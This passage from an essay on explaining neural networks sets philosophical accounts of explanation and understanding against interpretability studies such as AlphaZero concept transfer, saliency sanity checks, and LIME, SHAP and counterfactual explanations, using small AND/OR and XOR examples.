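To ask "why" here is only to ask which regularity in the world the model's behaviour corresponds to. Zednik illustrates this with a well-known story, probably apocryphal, about a network that learned to tell friendly tanks from enemy ones. In its photographs, all the friendly tanks stood in sunshine and all the enemy tanks under clouds, so the network sorted them correctly by the weather. Zednik concludes that many people who want to make a system transparent should study its environment rather than its internals.

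But studying the photographs won't reveal which regularity the network uses, because they contain both. Someone has to test the network, for instance on a photograph of a friendly tank under a cloudy sky.

To explain how a model produces its outputs, we do have to look inside it. Zednik describes a study by Hupkes and colleagues of networks that evaluate expressions such as 5 − ((2 − 3) + 7) from left to right. A network that worked out the innermost brackets first would represent −1 after reading the 3, while one that kept a running total, flipping signs where necessary, would represent 6. Both strategies give the correct answer, −1, so a correct answer doesn't show which one a network uses. Hupkes and colleagues trained additional networks to estimate these intermediate values from the hidden units' activations. The results fitted the running total better.

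Zednik's matching of questions to people is less convincing as a limit on what each person may ask. He defends answering applicants' why-questions but not their how-questions on the grounds that applicants own their data, while the company owns the model's internal workings. This argument concerns ownership rather than what would explain a refusal. If the model gave an applicant a bad score because the clerk typed her date of birth in the wrong format, she needs the kind of answer that Zednik assigns to the clerk.

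### One wrong label, four accounts of explanation

Philosophers of science disagree about what makes something an explanation, and several of their accounts were designed for statistical cases. Suppose a classifier labels a photograph of a cow on a beach "camel". The cow is lying down. Here are some invented results for 1,000 test photographs of cows:

| Photographs of cows | Number | Labelled "camel" | Share |
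|---|---|---|---|
| On grass | 950 | 19 | 2% |
| On sand, standing | 30 | 12 | 40% |
| On sand, lying down | 20 | 18 | 90% |
| All | 1,000 | 49 | 4.9% |

In the 1960s, Carl Hempel proposed the inductive-statistical model, in which an explanation is an argument that the event was to be expected. One premise is a statistical law, another places the case under that law, and together they make the event highly probable. For example, the classifier labels 90% of cows lying on sand "camel", and this cow is lying on sand, so we should have expected the mistake. Hempel also required us to use the most specific relevant information we have. Otherwise we could argue from the bottom row that the classifier would almost certainly not say "camel". If a *standing* cow on sand gets the same wrong label, the sand seems just as important, but Hempel's model cannot explain the mistake because its probability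 was only 40%.

Wesley Salmon dropped the requirement of high probability in 1971. In his statistical-relevance model, an explanation lists the factors that change the probability of the outcome and says which group the case belongs to. Sand raises the probability of "camel" from 4.9% to 60% (30 of 50), and posture then moves it up to 90% or down to 40%. This explains the standing cow's label as well. But Salmon also required the groups to be homogeneous, meaning that no further relevant factor could divide them. An ordinary classifier always gives the same label to the same pixels, so if we keep adding relevant details, every probability ends up at 0 or 1 and the explanation becomes a description of individual images. To get a useful explanation, someone has to decide when to stop adding details.

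A table of frequencies also can't separate factors that always occur together. If one photographer took all the beach pictures and put a watermark on each, the figures would be the same whether the classifier responded to the sand or to the watermark. James Woodward's interventionist account, in *Making Things Happen* (2003), addresses this problem by requiring an explanation to show how the outcome would have been different if we had changed one factor and left the others alone. We could put the same cow on grass and keep the watermark, then put it back on sand and remove the watermark. If only the first change corrects the label, the background made the difference. The loan statement counts as an explanation by this standard. Models are well suited to such experiments because we can change any pixel, but it is hard to change only one factor. Moving a cow onto grass may leave odd edges and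 shadows, and the classifier may respond to those.

Mechanists want to know about the parts between a model's input and its output. Creel quotes Machamer, Darden and Craver's definition of mechanisms as "entities and activities organized such that they are productive of regular changes". For the cow, a mechanist would want to know which units respond to sand and which to the shape of an animal lying down, and how their connections raise the score for "camel" above the score for "cow". Changing the background would not be enough to show this. A mechanistic explanation requires access to the inside of the network, and the chip study shows that access may not be sufficient. The mechanist account is compatible with Woodward's, since we can intervene on a unit as well as on a pixel. But the two disagree about whether the loan statement is an explanation, because it mentions no parts.

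### Four things to explain

The cow photograph raises at least four questions:

1. Why did the network label this photograph "camel"?
2. Why does it often label cows on sand "camel"?
3. Why did training produce a network that does this?
4. Why does the network still get most new photographs right?

An answer to one of these questions may not answer the next. This photograph might have got its label because of a smudge on the lens, which would not explain the labels given to other cows on sand. Even a full description of the mechanism behind the pattern would not explain why training produced it. Creel describes how Google researchers generated images to show what a network had learned to recognise as a dumbbell. The dumbbells in the images had parts of arms attached. The researchers suggested that the network might never have been trained on a picture of a dumbbell without an arm holding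 it. If so, the explanation is a fact about the training photographs, which nobody could have found by examining any unit. The answer to the fourth question also depends on the world outside the network. If more farmers kept their cows on beaches, the network would make more mistakes even though its weights were unchanged.

*There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) mainly addresses the last two questions. Simon and colleagues point out that researchers can record every weight and activation at every step of training, yet no unified theory explains why networks learn as well as they do. They attribute this to complexity rather than hidden information. They expect progress from a "learning mechanics", a mathematical theory that predicts averages and other coarse quantities instead of following each weight.

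Deep linear networks, which have several layers but no activation functions, show what such an answer looks like. The smallest has one weight in each of two layers, a and b, so its output is a·b·x. Suppose the right answer is always m·x, where m measures how strongly the input is related to the answer. If the weights start out equal and training takes very small steps, their product s = a·b changes at the rate

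ds/dt = 2s(m − s)

with time measured in suitable units. The product grows slowly at first, then quickly, and levels off at m. Starting from s = 0.01, it gets halfway to its final value at time 0.75 if m is 4, but only at time 2.3 if m is 1. At time 0.75, the weaker relationship has reached just 4% of its final strength. Andrew Saxe and colleagues showed in 2014 that, with suitable inputs and starting weights, training in larger linear networks splits into separate equations of this kind, one for each pattern in the data. The network therefore learns strong patterns before weak ones.

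If sand predicted "camel" more strongly than body shape did, a network like this would learn about sand first, and might have learned little about shape if training ended early. This explanation would answer the third question using only the data and the learning rule, without mentioning any part of the finished network, and would apply to every network trained the same way. But real image classifiers are not linear. Simon and colleagues report that nonlinear networks also often learn simpler functions first, but each solvable nonlinear model covers only a small part of what happens in training.

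An answer to the fourth question has to mention regularities in the data that networks happen to be good at picking up, because a theorem about learning shows that no single strategy can generalise well on completely arbitrary data. Studies of image generators, which turn random noise into pictures, support the idea that the details of an individual network matter less here. Researchers found that models with different architectures produced nearly identical pictures from the same noise. A list of one model's parts would not explain why a differently built model behaves the same way.

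Researchers can also predict some of this behaviour without being able to explain it. Under scaling laws, test error falls as a power of quantities such as network size. On Hempel's account, such a law would help explain why a larger model has a lower error, because it lets us expect that result. But Simon and colleagues say that nobody knows why the error follows a power law, or can reliably derive the exponent for realistic models from the data and architecture. Timothy Nguyen adds that most predictions about deep learning apply only in closely related settings, whereas the same law of gravity covers both falling objects on Earth and the Moon's orbit.

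The title of Simon and colleagues' paper is therefore a forecast, and even if it comes true, answering the first two questions will require other methods. Simon and colleagues describe their proposed theory as the physics of deep learning, and mechanistic interpretability, which looks for meaningful parts inside trained networks, as its biology. An engineer could not use an equation for how quickly a network learns strong patterns to find out which units respond to sand.

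## What would count as understanding a model?

Suppose a colleague tells an engineer that a classifier labelled a cow "camel" because of the sand in the image. If the colleague is right and usually reliable, the engineer now knows why the classifier made the mistake. But she may still have no idea how it would label a cow on snow or a camel on grass. Many philosophers would say that she knows the reason but doesn't yet understand it. Duncan Pritchard gives the example of a child who learns from a fire officer that faulty wiring burned the house down, but has no conception of how wiring could start a fire.

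### Knowing why and understanding why

Philosophers separate understanding from knowledge for several reasons. A reliable person can pass on knowledge in one sentence, but understanding usually takes more work. Understanding also comes in degrees, whereas people either know that Paris is the capital of France or don't. Jonathan Kvanvig adds that luck can prevent knowledge without preventing understanding. If someone happens to pick the one accurate history of the Comanche from a shelf of bad ones, she doesn't know what she reads there, but in his view she can still understand it. Stephen Grimm disagrees and treats understanding as knowledge of causes.

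On a widely held account, understanding something means grasping how things depend on one another. "Grasp" is a metaphor, and philosophers usually explain it as a set of abilities. For Alison Hills, these include following an explanation, putting it in one's own words, and drawing the right conclusion about a similar case. The engineer can repeat her colleague's explanation but lacks the last of these abilities, because she can't apply it to snow.

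Henk de Regt argues in *Understanding Scientific Understanding* (2017) that understanding depends on skill. On his account, scientists understand a phenomenon if they can explain it with a theory that is intelligible to them, and if the explanation is consistent and fits the evidence. One sign that a theory is intelligible to them is that they can see its typical consequences without exact calculation. When a gas is heated in a closed container, for example, its molecules move faster and hit the walls harder and more often, so the pressure rises. Anyone who knows the kinetic theory of gases can work this out without numbers. Someone who lacks the relevant skills may find the same theory unintelligible.

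Michael Strevens holds that a person understands a phenomenon if and only if she grasps a correct explanation of it, so skill alone is not enough. Eighteenth-century chemists skilfully explained burning as the release of phlogiston, a substance that doesn't exist. De Regt is willing to credit them with some understanding of combustion, but Strevens's account rules this out.

### Does understanding have to rest on truths?

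Strevens's requirement seems to rule out too much, because scientists rely on models they know to be false. The ideal gas law treats molecules as having no size and not attracting each other, which isn't true of any real gas. Catherine Elgin argues that the ideal gas still helps us understand real gases, because it displays features they share and the differences are negligible for many purposes. She calls such models "felicitous falsehoods" and thinks that an account of understanding without them would leave out much of our best science.

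Whether the differences are negligible depends on the conditions. For carbon dioxide at 27 °C and a pressure of one bar, the law is wrong by less than 1%. If we squeeze the gas into a fiftieth of the volume, the law predicts 50 bar, but the actual pressure is about 40.

Strevens replies that an idealisation, read properly, conveys a truth. Setting the size of the molecules to zero indicates that their size makes no difference to how pressure and volume are related in a thin gas. Physicists who use the law don't believe that molecules have no size, so their understanding doesn't depend on that falsehood. This account works well for thin gases, but Collin Rice objects that many models also distort factors that do matter, and that we can't always divide a model into an accurate part and a harmlessly false one.

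Any explanation of a large network that a person can follow will leave out or distort most of what the network computes. "It responds to sand", for example, ignores millions of weights. On Strevens's view, someone would have to show that those weights make no difference to the behaviour in question. On Elgin's view, the difference must be small enough for the purpose, and a careful user should know where the simplification breaks down. Physicists can find where a simplified account of a gas breaks down by measuring the gas under pressure. Few simplified accounts of networks specify where they break down, which matters for Will Fleisher's attempt to use Elgin's view to defend explanations of AI outputs.

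### Testing a claim to understand

These accounts suggest tests for someone who claims to understand a network:

- **Prediction:** she can say what the network will output for new inputs. Running a copy doesn't count, or the simulated microprocessor would have given its researchers all the understanding they wanted. This is close to de Regt's sign of intelligibility.
- **Intervention:** she can say what will happen if someone changes a weight or switches off a unit. This tests her grasp of dependence. It also tests whether her explanation is correct, as Strevens requires, because a false story about the parts is likely to give a wrong prediction when one of them changes.
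- **Failure:** she can say in advance where the network will go wrong, as a careful user of Elgin's falsehoods should.
- **Building:** she can construct something equivalent without copying the weights.

*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) counts support for intervention among the main virtues of mechanistic explanations. It also warns researchers against neglecting behaviour, since how a system fails and the odd results it gives in unusual cases can reveal which algorithm it uses. A good answer to the failure test can therefore help someone prepare for the intervention test.

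The two XOR networks from the first section show how the tests can come apart. Both output 1 when exactly one input is on, but the first does it by counting the inputs and the second by comparing them. Suppose Anna has learned only the rule. She can predict all four outputs, and she can build an equivalent with one line of code. But she can't say what would happen if someone fixed the hidden unit h2 at 0, because this depends on which network she has:

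| x1 | x2 | Output of both networks | First network, h2 off | Second network, h2 off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 |

Ben has the first network's nine numbers, so he can fill in its column and work out that it outputs 1 when both inputs are 0.5. But he can't tell whether that output is a failure until someone explains what the inputs stand for. If they are switches that sometimes stick halfway, it may be a dangerous failure. Conversely, someone who has used an image classifier for years may know exactly which photographs not to trust it on, but be unable to say anything about its units.

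### Understanding the training instead

Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, suggest looking for understanding in how a network is made. Fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects, and students learn to follow such code in a course. Training then produces millions of weights that nobody can follow. They argue that, at least for now, we understand a network best through its architecture (how its units are arranged and connected), its learning rule, its objective (the loss) and its data.

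They support this with an argument about compression. Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, but a player who follows three rules will never lose. Go has roughly 10^1600 reasonably probable games, and nobody has found a short set of rules for playing it well. Any short list of rules for Go leaves out others that still matter a great deal.

Recognising objects is more like Go, because the world is full of facts that don't follow from anything simpler. Balloons are made of rubber or foil, and children and clowns often hold them. A network that performs well has to store many such facts, so a short description can't perform equally well. Lillicrap and Kording report that researchers could not readily shrink networks trained on ImageNet, a standard set of photographs, below about 100,000 parameters, and even the shrunken networks were not readable.

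This is a good argument against a short description that does everything the network does. It's a weaker argument against understanding, which may require much less than such a description. A telephone directory is also hard to compress, but anyone can understand that it lists names in alphabetical order, each with a number. If a network kept its procedure separate from its stored facts, we might understand the procedure without examining the facts. Whether trained networks are divided this way is an empirical question, and Lillicrap and Kording don't rule it out. They imagine an "intermediate language" in which people could write a powerful image recogniser without training one.

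Their proposal does well on the building test, since anyone with the four ingredients and enough computing power can train a similar network. It also helps engineers make useful changes, such as adapting a method to a new task, where finished weights are little help. But it does badly on intervention. The same four ingredients can produce either XOR network, so Anna can't use them to tell which one she has. In larger systems, the ingredients may not even determine how well the network performs, because, as Timothy Nguyen notes, different implementations of a learning algorithm can give significantly different results.

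We also don't understand the data, which are one of the four ingredients, just because we have them. Lillicrap and Kording concede that we could read out every image and label to someone without giving her a meaningful grasp of the whole. And a student who can follow every line of the training code still doesn't know why the network classifies new photographs correctly.

The ability to build something is also an odd test of whether someone understands it. Astronomers understand a good deal about stars but can't make one. Anna can reproduce a network's behaviour without knowing how the network works.

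### Understanding for a purpose

If the tests can give different results, we need a way to choose between them. In *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, Páez (2020) argues that the purpose of an explanation is to make a model or decision understandable to the people who receive it, so researchers need an account of understanding before they can say whether an explanation works. Páez drops the requirement that explanations be true, which he considers impossible to meet for many machine learning models. He asks instead which methods suit a given model and the needs of the people trying to understand it.

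Páez prefers to use a simpler model that approximates the complicated one. It can give people what philosophers call objectual understanding, a grasp of the model as a whole rather than of why it made one decision. He also thinks that explaining a single decision post hoc requires such an approximation.

Suppose a short decision tree agrees with a bank's network on 9,500 of 10,000 applicants. The tree may be enough for a manager who wants to know roughly what kind of customer the bank is turning away. But it can't explain the network's decisions on the other 500 applicants, because it decides those cases differently. Even among the 9,500, it may reach the same decision in a different way. Páez's approach explains why the tree can be good enough for the manager but useless to an applicant who wants to contest a refusal.

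Under a purely pragmatic standard, any story that satisfies its audience might also count as an explanation. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI), the goodness criteria and the grasp-ability test* (2018) favours pragmatic theories for AI too, on the grounds that an explanation is pointless if users can't understand it, but acknowledges that the standard must not become too subjective. The tests above are one way to prevent this. A person's purpose determines which test she should take, but she passes only if her answers match the network's actual behaviour. An applicant who feels she understands why she was refused, but wrongly predicts that a higher income would reverse the decision, has failed the test that matters to her. Finding out whether explanations improve people's predictions requires experiments on users.

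### Understanding the world through a model

Scientists often care less about a network than about what it predicts, such as disease or the climate. In *Understanding from Machine Learning Models*, the philosopher Emily Sullivan argues that they can use a network to understand these phenomena without understanding the network itself. In her view, the main obstacle is "link uncertainty", a lack of evidence connecting the network to the phenomenon.

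Her simplest example is Thomas Schelling's model of segregation. Two kinds of coin lie on a checkerboard. If more than 70% of a coin's neighbours are of the other kind, it moves to the nearest free square, and this continues until no coin moves. The board ends up segregated, although every coin would tolerate being in a minority. The model shows how segregation *could* arise from mild preferences, without institutional racism, but not that real neighbourhoods became segregated that way. For years nobody tested whether they had. Later surveys provided some limited evidence that preferences are an actual cause. The model was simple and transparent throughout, so the lack of evidence connecting it to real neighbourhoods must have been what limited understanding.

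Sullivan also argues that ignorance of a model's internals is often harmless. A computer can calculate 7! (7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1) in at least two ways, and a climate scientist whose program uses factorials doesn't need to know which method it follows. She accepts that some opacity would matter. If all we knew about Schelling's model was that mixed boards go in and segregated boards come out, it would explain nothing. But we know more than that about deep networks, because we know how their developers train and test them.

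Sullivan's main case is Deep Patient, a network that researchers trained on the medical records of about 700,000 people. They tested it on 76,214 patients and 78 conditions, and it predicted new diagnoses more accurately than competing models. One of its developers said, "we can build these models, but we don't know how they work." Sullivan thinks it still explains how it is possible to predict schizophrenia from past records. It doesn't explain why anyone develops schizophrenia, she says, because there is a lack of evidence that its indicators are causes rather than stand-ins. Doctors have much better evidence linking the appearance of a mole to skin cancer, so a network that classifies moles can contribute more to their understanding.

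Tim Räz and Claus Beisbart reply that our poor understanding of networks does limit what we can understand through them. They reject the comparison with factorials. We can ignore how a program calculates 7! because we know exactly which function it is supposed to calculate. Nobody has a comparable description of the function that recognises handwritten digits. Even for black-and-white images of 28 by 28 pixels, there are about 10^236 possible inputs, and the standard data set contains 70,000 labelled images. They add that Deep Patient shows that a certain kind of prediction is possible, not how the disease might arise.

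Räz and Beisbart's central argument is that we often don't know whether a network succeeds for reasons that have anything to do with the phenomenon. They draw on a well-known experiment in which researchers randomly shuffled the labels on training images. The networks learned the labels anyway, which they could only do by memorising them. The same kind of network trained on the correct labels does well on new images, and existing theory couldn't fully explain the difference. The pneumonia model also predicted well, but doctors who used it to learn about asthma would have wrongly concluded that asthma is protective.

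Sullivan could classify the asthma case as link uncertainty, since the model's pattern doesn't match the causes of death. But we can't check whether asthma really lowers the risk until we know that the model relies on it, and finding that out is a way of understanding the model. Räz and Beisbart seem right that the two problems can't be separated as cleanly as Sullivan's argument requires. They agree with her that networks can help in weaker ways, by revealing correlations or suggesting hypotheses. Sullivan has since qualified her view in *Inductive Risk, Understanding, and Opaque Machine Learning Models* (2022), arguing that when mistakes would be more serious, scientists need stronger evidence for the link and more transparency about the model.

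### What four grandmasters learned from AlphaZero

Chess is a good test for this dispute because the link is hardly in doubt. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program, plays the same game as people do, and better than any of them. It learned by playing against itself, and it combines a deep network, which suggests moves and estimates who is winning, with a search through possible continuations. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) tried to extract chess ideas from the program that people didn't already have, and teach them to grandmasters.

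They represented a concept as a direction in the network's activations, a list of numbers v with as many zeros as possible. To find one, they compared the continuation that AlphaZero chose in some position with continuations that it rejected. At every step, v had to match the activations for the chosen line at least as well as those for the rejected ones. This produced many candidates, which they filtered in two ways:

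1. They took an early version of AlphaZero that rarely found the final version's best move in positions illustrating the concept, trained it on some of these positions, and tested it on others. This stage removed 97.6% of the candidates.
2. They checked whether patterns from AlphaZero's own games could reconstruct v more accurately than patterns from human games could. This removed 27.1% of the rest.

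Four grandmasters then solved puzzles for three or four concepts each, with four puzzles per concept. Next they saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's preferred continuations, but without a name or description of the concept. Finally they solved new puzzles for the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
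| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 16 |
| All | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 52 (46%) |

(The published table gives the fourth grandmaster's last score as 7 of 15, but its percentages fit 7 of 16.) Results improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and got worse on two. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept. Schut and colleagues report a standard error of 0.12, which seems too small. If we treat the concepts as independent, gains and losses distributed this way imply a standard error of at least 0.32. That makes the improvement less certain, though it is probably still more than chance.

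It is harder to say what caused the grandmasters' improvement, because none of them took both sets of puzzles without the lesson in between, or had a lesson on randomly chosen positions. Schut and colleagues did test random positions on the early version of AlphaZero, which learned much less from them. They acknowledge that the grandmasters may simply have learned to look for stranger moves, and call the study a proof of concept.

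In one puzzle that illustrates the concept, the grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a natural square. AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke a pawn move by Black, then retreated it to that same square. Several moves later, White can give up the queen for a bishop and a knight and stand better, but only because the pawn move has exposed Black's king. If the pawn hadn't moved, White would be lost. The grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles for this concept before the lesson and two of four after it.

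The result gives Sullivan some support. The grandmasters seem to have learned something about chess from a network whose weights they never examined, in a domain with very little link uncertainty. For single positions, they received the kind of explanation that Räz and Beisbart ask for, since the continuation shows what depends on the pawn. But they could check that explanation on the board without knowing anything about AlphaZero. It is much less clear what the positions illustrating a concept have in common, and Schut and colleagues admit that their descriptions may not capture it. The researchers also had to look inside the network to choose the puzzles, so some understanding of the model contributed. To find out how much, they would have to compare these puzzles with equally difficult ones chosen without using the network's activations.

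The grandmasters did not learn how AlphaZero works, and they might not be able to predict the effect of altering a single unit. By contrast, an earlier study, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues' *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022), found that many familiar human concepts could be read out of the network's activations. We learn something about AlphaZero from this result, but little that is new about chess.

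The longer preprint of the teaching study, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), also describes an experiment on some familiar concepts, such as vacating a square for another piece. When the researchers pushed the network's activations in the direction of such a concept, it solved more puzzles on that theme, so these concepts passed a modest version of the intervention test. The researchers reported no such experiment for the new concepts they taught, which leaves less direct evidence that AlphaZero uses those concepts to choose its moves.

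## Do explanations of single outputs report what the model computed?

People who ask for an explanation often want to know about one output, such as a refused loan or a scan flagged as suspicious. Most post-hoc methods for explaining single outputs give each feature of the input a score. A feature in this sense is a property of the input, such as a pixel, a word or an income, and not a pattern inside the network. Counterfactual explanations instead describe a change to the input that would have led to a different output. Both kinds of explanation often look plausible, but they are faithful only if they match what the model computed.

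Two tiny networks show how the methods differ. Both use the hidden units of the first XOR network, h1 = max(0, x1 + x2) and h2 = max(0, x1 + x2 − 1). If the output is h2, the network computes AND, which is 1 only when both inputs are on. If the output is h1 − h2, it computes OR, which is 1 when at least one input is on. Suppose an output of 1 means refusing a loan, x1 stands for a low income and x2 for an unpaid debt. Both networks turn down an applicant who has both problems. If the bank uses AND, she can get the loan by solving either one, but if it uses OR, she has to solve both.

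### How the methods work

**Gradient saliency maps** show which pixels of an image most affect the score for a class such as "dog". Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, started from the linear case, where the size of a pixel's weight shows its importance. A deep network isn't linear, but close to a particular image I₀ its score S is roughly a weighted sum:

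S(I) ≈ w·I + b, where w = ∂S/∂I at I₀

Each entry of w is a slope that measures how fast the score changes as one pixel value changes. The calculation resembles a training step, except that the weights stay fixed and the pixels vary. The map shows the absolute value of each pixel's slope, or the largest of the three absolute values if the image has three colour channels.

A slope only describes very small changes. At (1, 1), the AND network has a slope of 1 for each input, but the OR network has a slope of 0 for both, because a slight decrease in either input makes no difference. The applicant's saliency map would be blank, although the OR network would approve her loan if she solved both problems. Integrated gradients, a later method, is meant to avoid this by starting from a baseline, an input that represents missing information, such as a black image. It averages each feature's slope along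 the straight line from the baseline to the actual input, then multiplies that average by the feature's total change. From (0, 0) to (1, 1), both networks have a slope of 1 for half the line and 0 for the other half, so every input scores 0.5.

**LIME** fits a simple model, called a surrogate, to the complicated model's behaviour around one input. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, proceed as follows:

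1. Divide the input into parts that people can recognise, such as words or patches of similar pixels.
2. Make many copies with random parts switched off, for example by deleting words or greying out patches.
3. Run the original model on every copy.
4. Fit a weighted sum of a few parts to the results, so that copies close to the original count for more.

The surrogate g minimises

Σ π(z)·(f(z) − g(z′))² + Ω(g), with π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)²/σ²)

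Here f is the original model, x the input, z an altered copy of x, and z′ a list of the parts still on in z. D measures the distance between x and z, σ sets the size of the neighbourhood, and Ω penalises complicated surrogates.

Ribeiro and colleagues used LIME on a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94% accuracy on test data. For one post, the important words included "Posting" and "Host", which come from the message header. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the "Atheism" class. The explanation showed that the classifier relied on a shortcut, which could not be seen from its accuracy alone.

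Suppose we halve a copy's weight for each input we switch off. The best-fitting surrogates for the two small networks are then −0.44 + 0.67·x1 + 0.67·x2 for AND and 0.44 + 0.33·x1 + 0.33·x2 for OR. If we weight all four copies equally, every input's coefficient becomes 0.5 in both surrogates. The coefficients therefore depend on how we define the neighbourhood as well as on the model.

**Shapley values** come from game theory, where they divide a group's winnings among its members. To score feature i, we add it to every possible set S of the other features and average the changes in the output:

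φᵢ = Σ [ |S|!·(n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S) ]

where n is the number of features and f(S) is the output when only the features in S are present. This is the same as switching the features on one at a time, in every possible order, and averaging what feature i adds. With a baseline of (0, 0) and two inputs, there are only two orders:

| Change in the output when x1 is switched on | AND | OR |
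|---|---|---|
| x1 first, then x2 | 0 − 0 = 0 | 1 − 0 = 1 |
| x2 first, then x1 | 1 − 0 = 1 | 1 − 1 = 0 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The calculation for x2 is identical. The applicant learns that her income and debt contributed equally, but not whether she has to deal with both.

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, built the popular SHAP method on these values. They showed that among methods that add up feature scores, only Shapley values have three desirable properties. The scores and a base value add up to the output, a missing feature scores zero, and a feature's score doesn't go down if the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much as before in every combination. SHAP's users often cite this uniqueness in its favour, but it also means that no method of this kind can have all three properties and still give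 AND and OR different scores at (1, 1).

For real networks, SHAP usually relies on sampling, because n features have 2ⁿ subsets, more than a billion for 30 features. Most models also can't run with an input missing, so SHAP averages the model's output over values of that input from the data, often assuming that features are independent. The lender in an earlier section had two nearly equal income figures for each applicant, one from a tax return and one from bank statements. Under this assumption, SHAP would evaluate the lender's model on applicants whose two figures are far apart.

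**Counterfactual explanations** look for the smallest change that produces a different output. In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, published in 2017, the search keeps the model's weights fixed and adjusts a new input x′ to minimise

λ·(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

where y′ is the desired output and d measures the distance from the original input x. The factor λ increases until f(x′) is close enough to y′. The recommended distance adds up the changes in all the features, after dividing each by how much that feature typically varies in the data. This favours changes to only a few features, which are easier to explain.

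Here the two networks come apart. Switching off either input changes AND's output from 1 to 0, whereas OR's output changes only if we switch off both. The table compares all the results at (1, 1):

| Method | AND | OR |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 1 and 1 | 0 and 0 |
| LIME (weights halve with each input off) | 0.67 and 0.67 | 0.33 and 0.33 |
| Integrated gradients, Shapley values | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
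| Counterfactual | Switch off either input | Switch off both inputs |

Each of these results correctly answers a different question about the network, so calling one of them faithful makes little sense without saying which question it is supposed to answer. The applicant asked what she should change, so the counterfactual suits her best.

Counterfactuals also have weaknesses, one of which is that the result depends on how distance is measured. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* applies the method to a network that predicts law students' first-year grades from their earlier grade average, entrance exam score and race. One Black student with a grade average of 3.3 and an exam score of 28 had a below-average prediction. Under a simple distance measure, the nearest counterfactual with an average prediction had a grade average of 5.3, which is off the usual American scale.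 Under a measure adjusted for the spread of each feature, it had a grade average of 3.4 and an exam score of 33.4. Both counterfactuals also changed the student's race to white, which shows that the prediction depended on race. But if the nearest counterfactual leaves race unchanged, race may still have affected the prediction. For images, the search tends to find imperceptibly small changes to many pixels, which tell people very little about why a photograph got its label.

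### Saliency maps for broken networks

A saliency map that highlights a bird looks right to people because they would also look at the bird. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested whether such maps depend on the network. They replaced a trained image classifier's weights with random numbers, layer by layer, starting from the output. At each stage they made new maps and compared them with the originals, mainly by the rank correlation between pixel scores. A network with random weights has learned nothing, so a method that describes what a network has learned should produce a very different map.

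The maps from plain gradients changed when layers were randomised, as did those from Grad-CAM, a method that works with the last convolutional layer instead of the pixels. Guided backpropagation, which sets negative slopes to zero on their way back through the network, gave practically the same map however many layers were random. With integrated gradients, the outline of the bird remained visible after much of the network had been randomised, but the correlation with the original map fell to about zero when the comparison included each score's sign. Integrated gradients multiplies slopes by pixel values, so some of the picture shows up in the map whatever the slopes are.

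In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of the training images and trained networks to memorise the shuffled labels with more than 95% accuracy. For a handwritten zero, the map from guided backpropagation still marked most of the digit as positive evidence, although the labels were unrelated to the digits. Adebayo and colleagues compare such maps to the output of an edge detector, a program that outlines objects without any training.

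Later work has qualified these results. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) reports that the outcome of the random-weights test depends on the data. The experiments used images with two objects, such as a shape and a digit. One network was trained to label the shape and another to label the digit. Guided backpropagation highlighted the object that determined the label, and its maps for a random network looked different from those for a trained one, so it passed the test on these tasks, as did plain gradients. The original photographs often had one prominent object, which may be why the maps for trained and random networks looked so similar.

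*Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applied the test to a new type of image classifier. The maps changed substantially as the classifier's layers were randomised, and the paper takes this as a sign that they show what the model really sees. That conclusion needs more evidence, because a method that assigned pixel scores by scrambling the network's weights would also give different maps for different weights, and it would explain nothing. Passing the test is therefore only weak evidence for a method, although failing it is a good reason to reject the method for a given task.

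### When the methods disagree

Engineers often run several explanation methods on the same output and hope the results match. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who regularly used such tools. Almost always, 22 of them used more than one method, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. They were bothered when the methods gave different top features, ranked them differently or gave them different signs, but they expected the numbers to differ because the scales do. One data scientist had seen a past bankruptcy count towards a loan refusal in one explanation and against it in another.

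Krishna and colleagues then compared six methods, including LIME, a version of SHAP and integrated gradients, on tables, news articles and photographs:

- For a network trained on the COMPAS data, which has seven features, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the features in partly opposite orders for some defendants.
- For a network that sorted news articles by topic, they compared each method's 11 most important words. Most pairs put fewer than 10% of these words in the same position.
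- For photographs, LIME and SHAP agreed well when they scored patches of pixels, with a rank correlation of 0.90. But on single pixels, the correlation between integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients of slightly noisy copies, was 0.001.

They also showed pairs of conflicting explanations to about 25 researchers and engineers and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of the responses, people either used an arbitrary rule, such as choosing their favourite method, or didn't know how to decide.

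Krishna and colleagues suggest that complicated models are harder to approximate, so different methods err in different ways. That may partly explain why the methods disagree, but the AND and OR networks show that methods can disagree even when none of them is wrong. An engineer who understands what each method measures can sometimes settle the conflict by deciding which question she wants to answer, though the responses suggest that few people do this.

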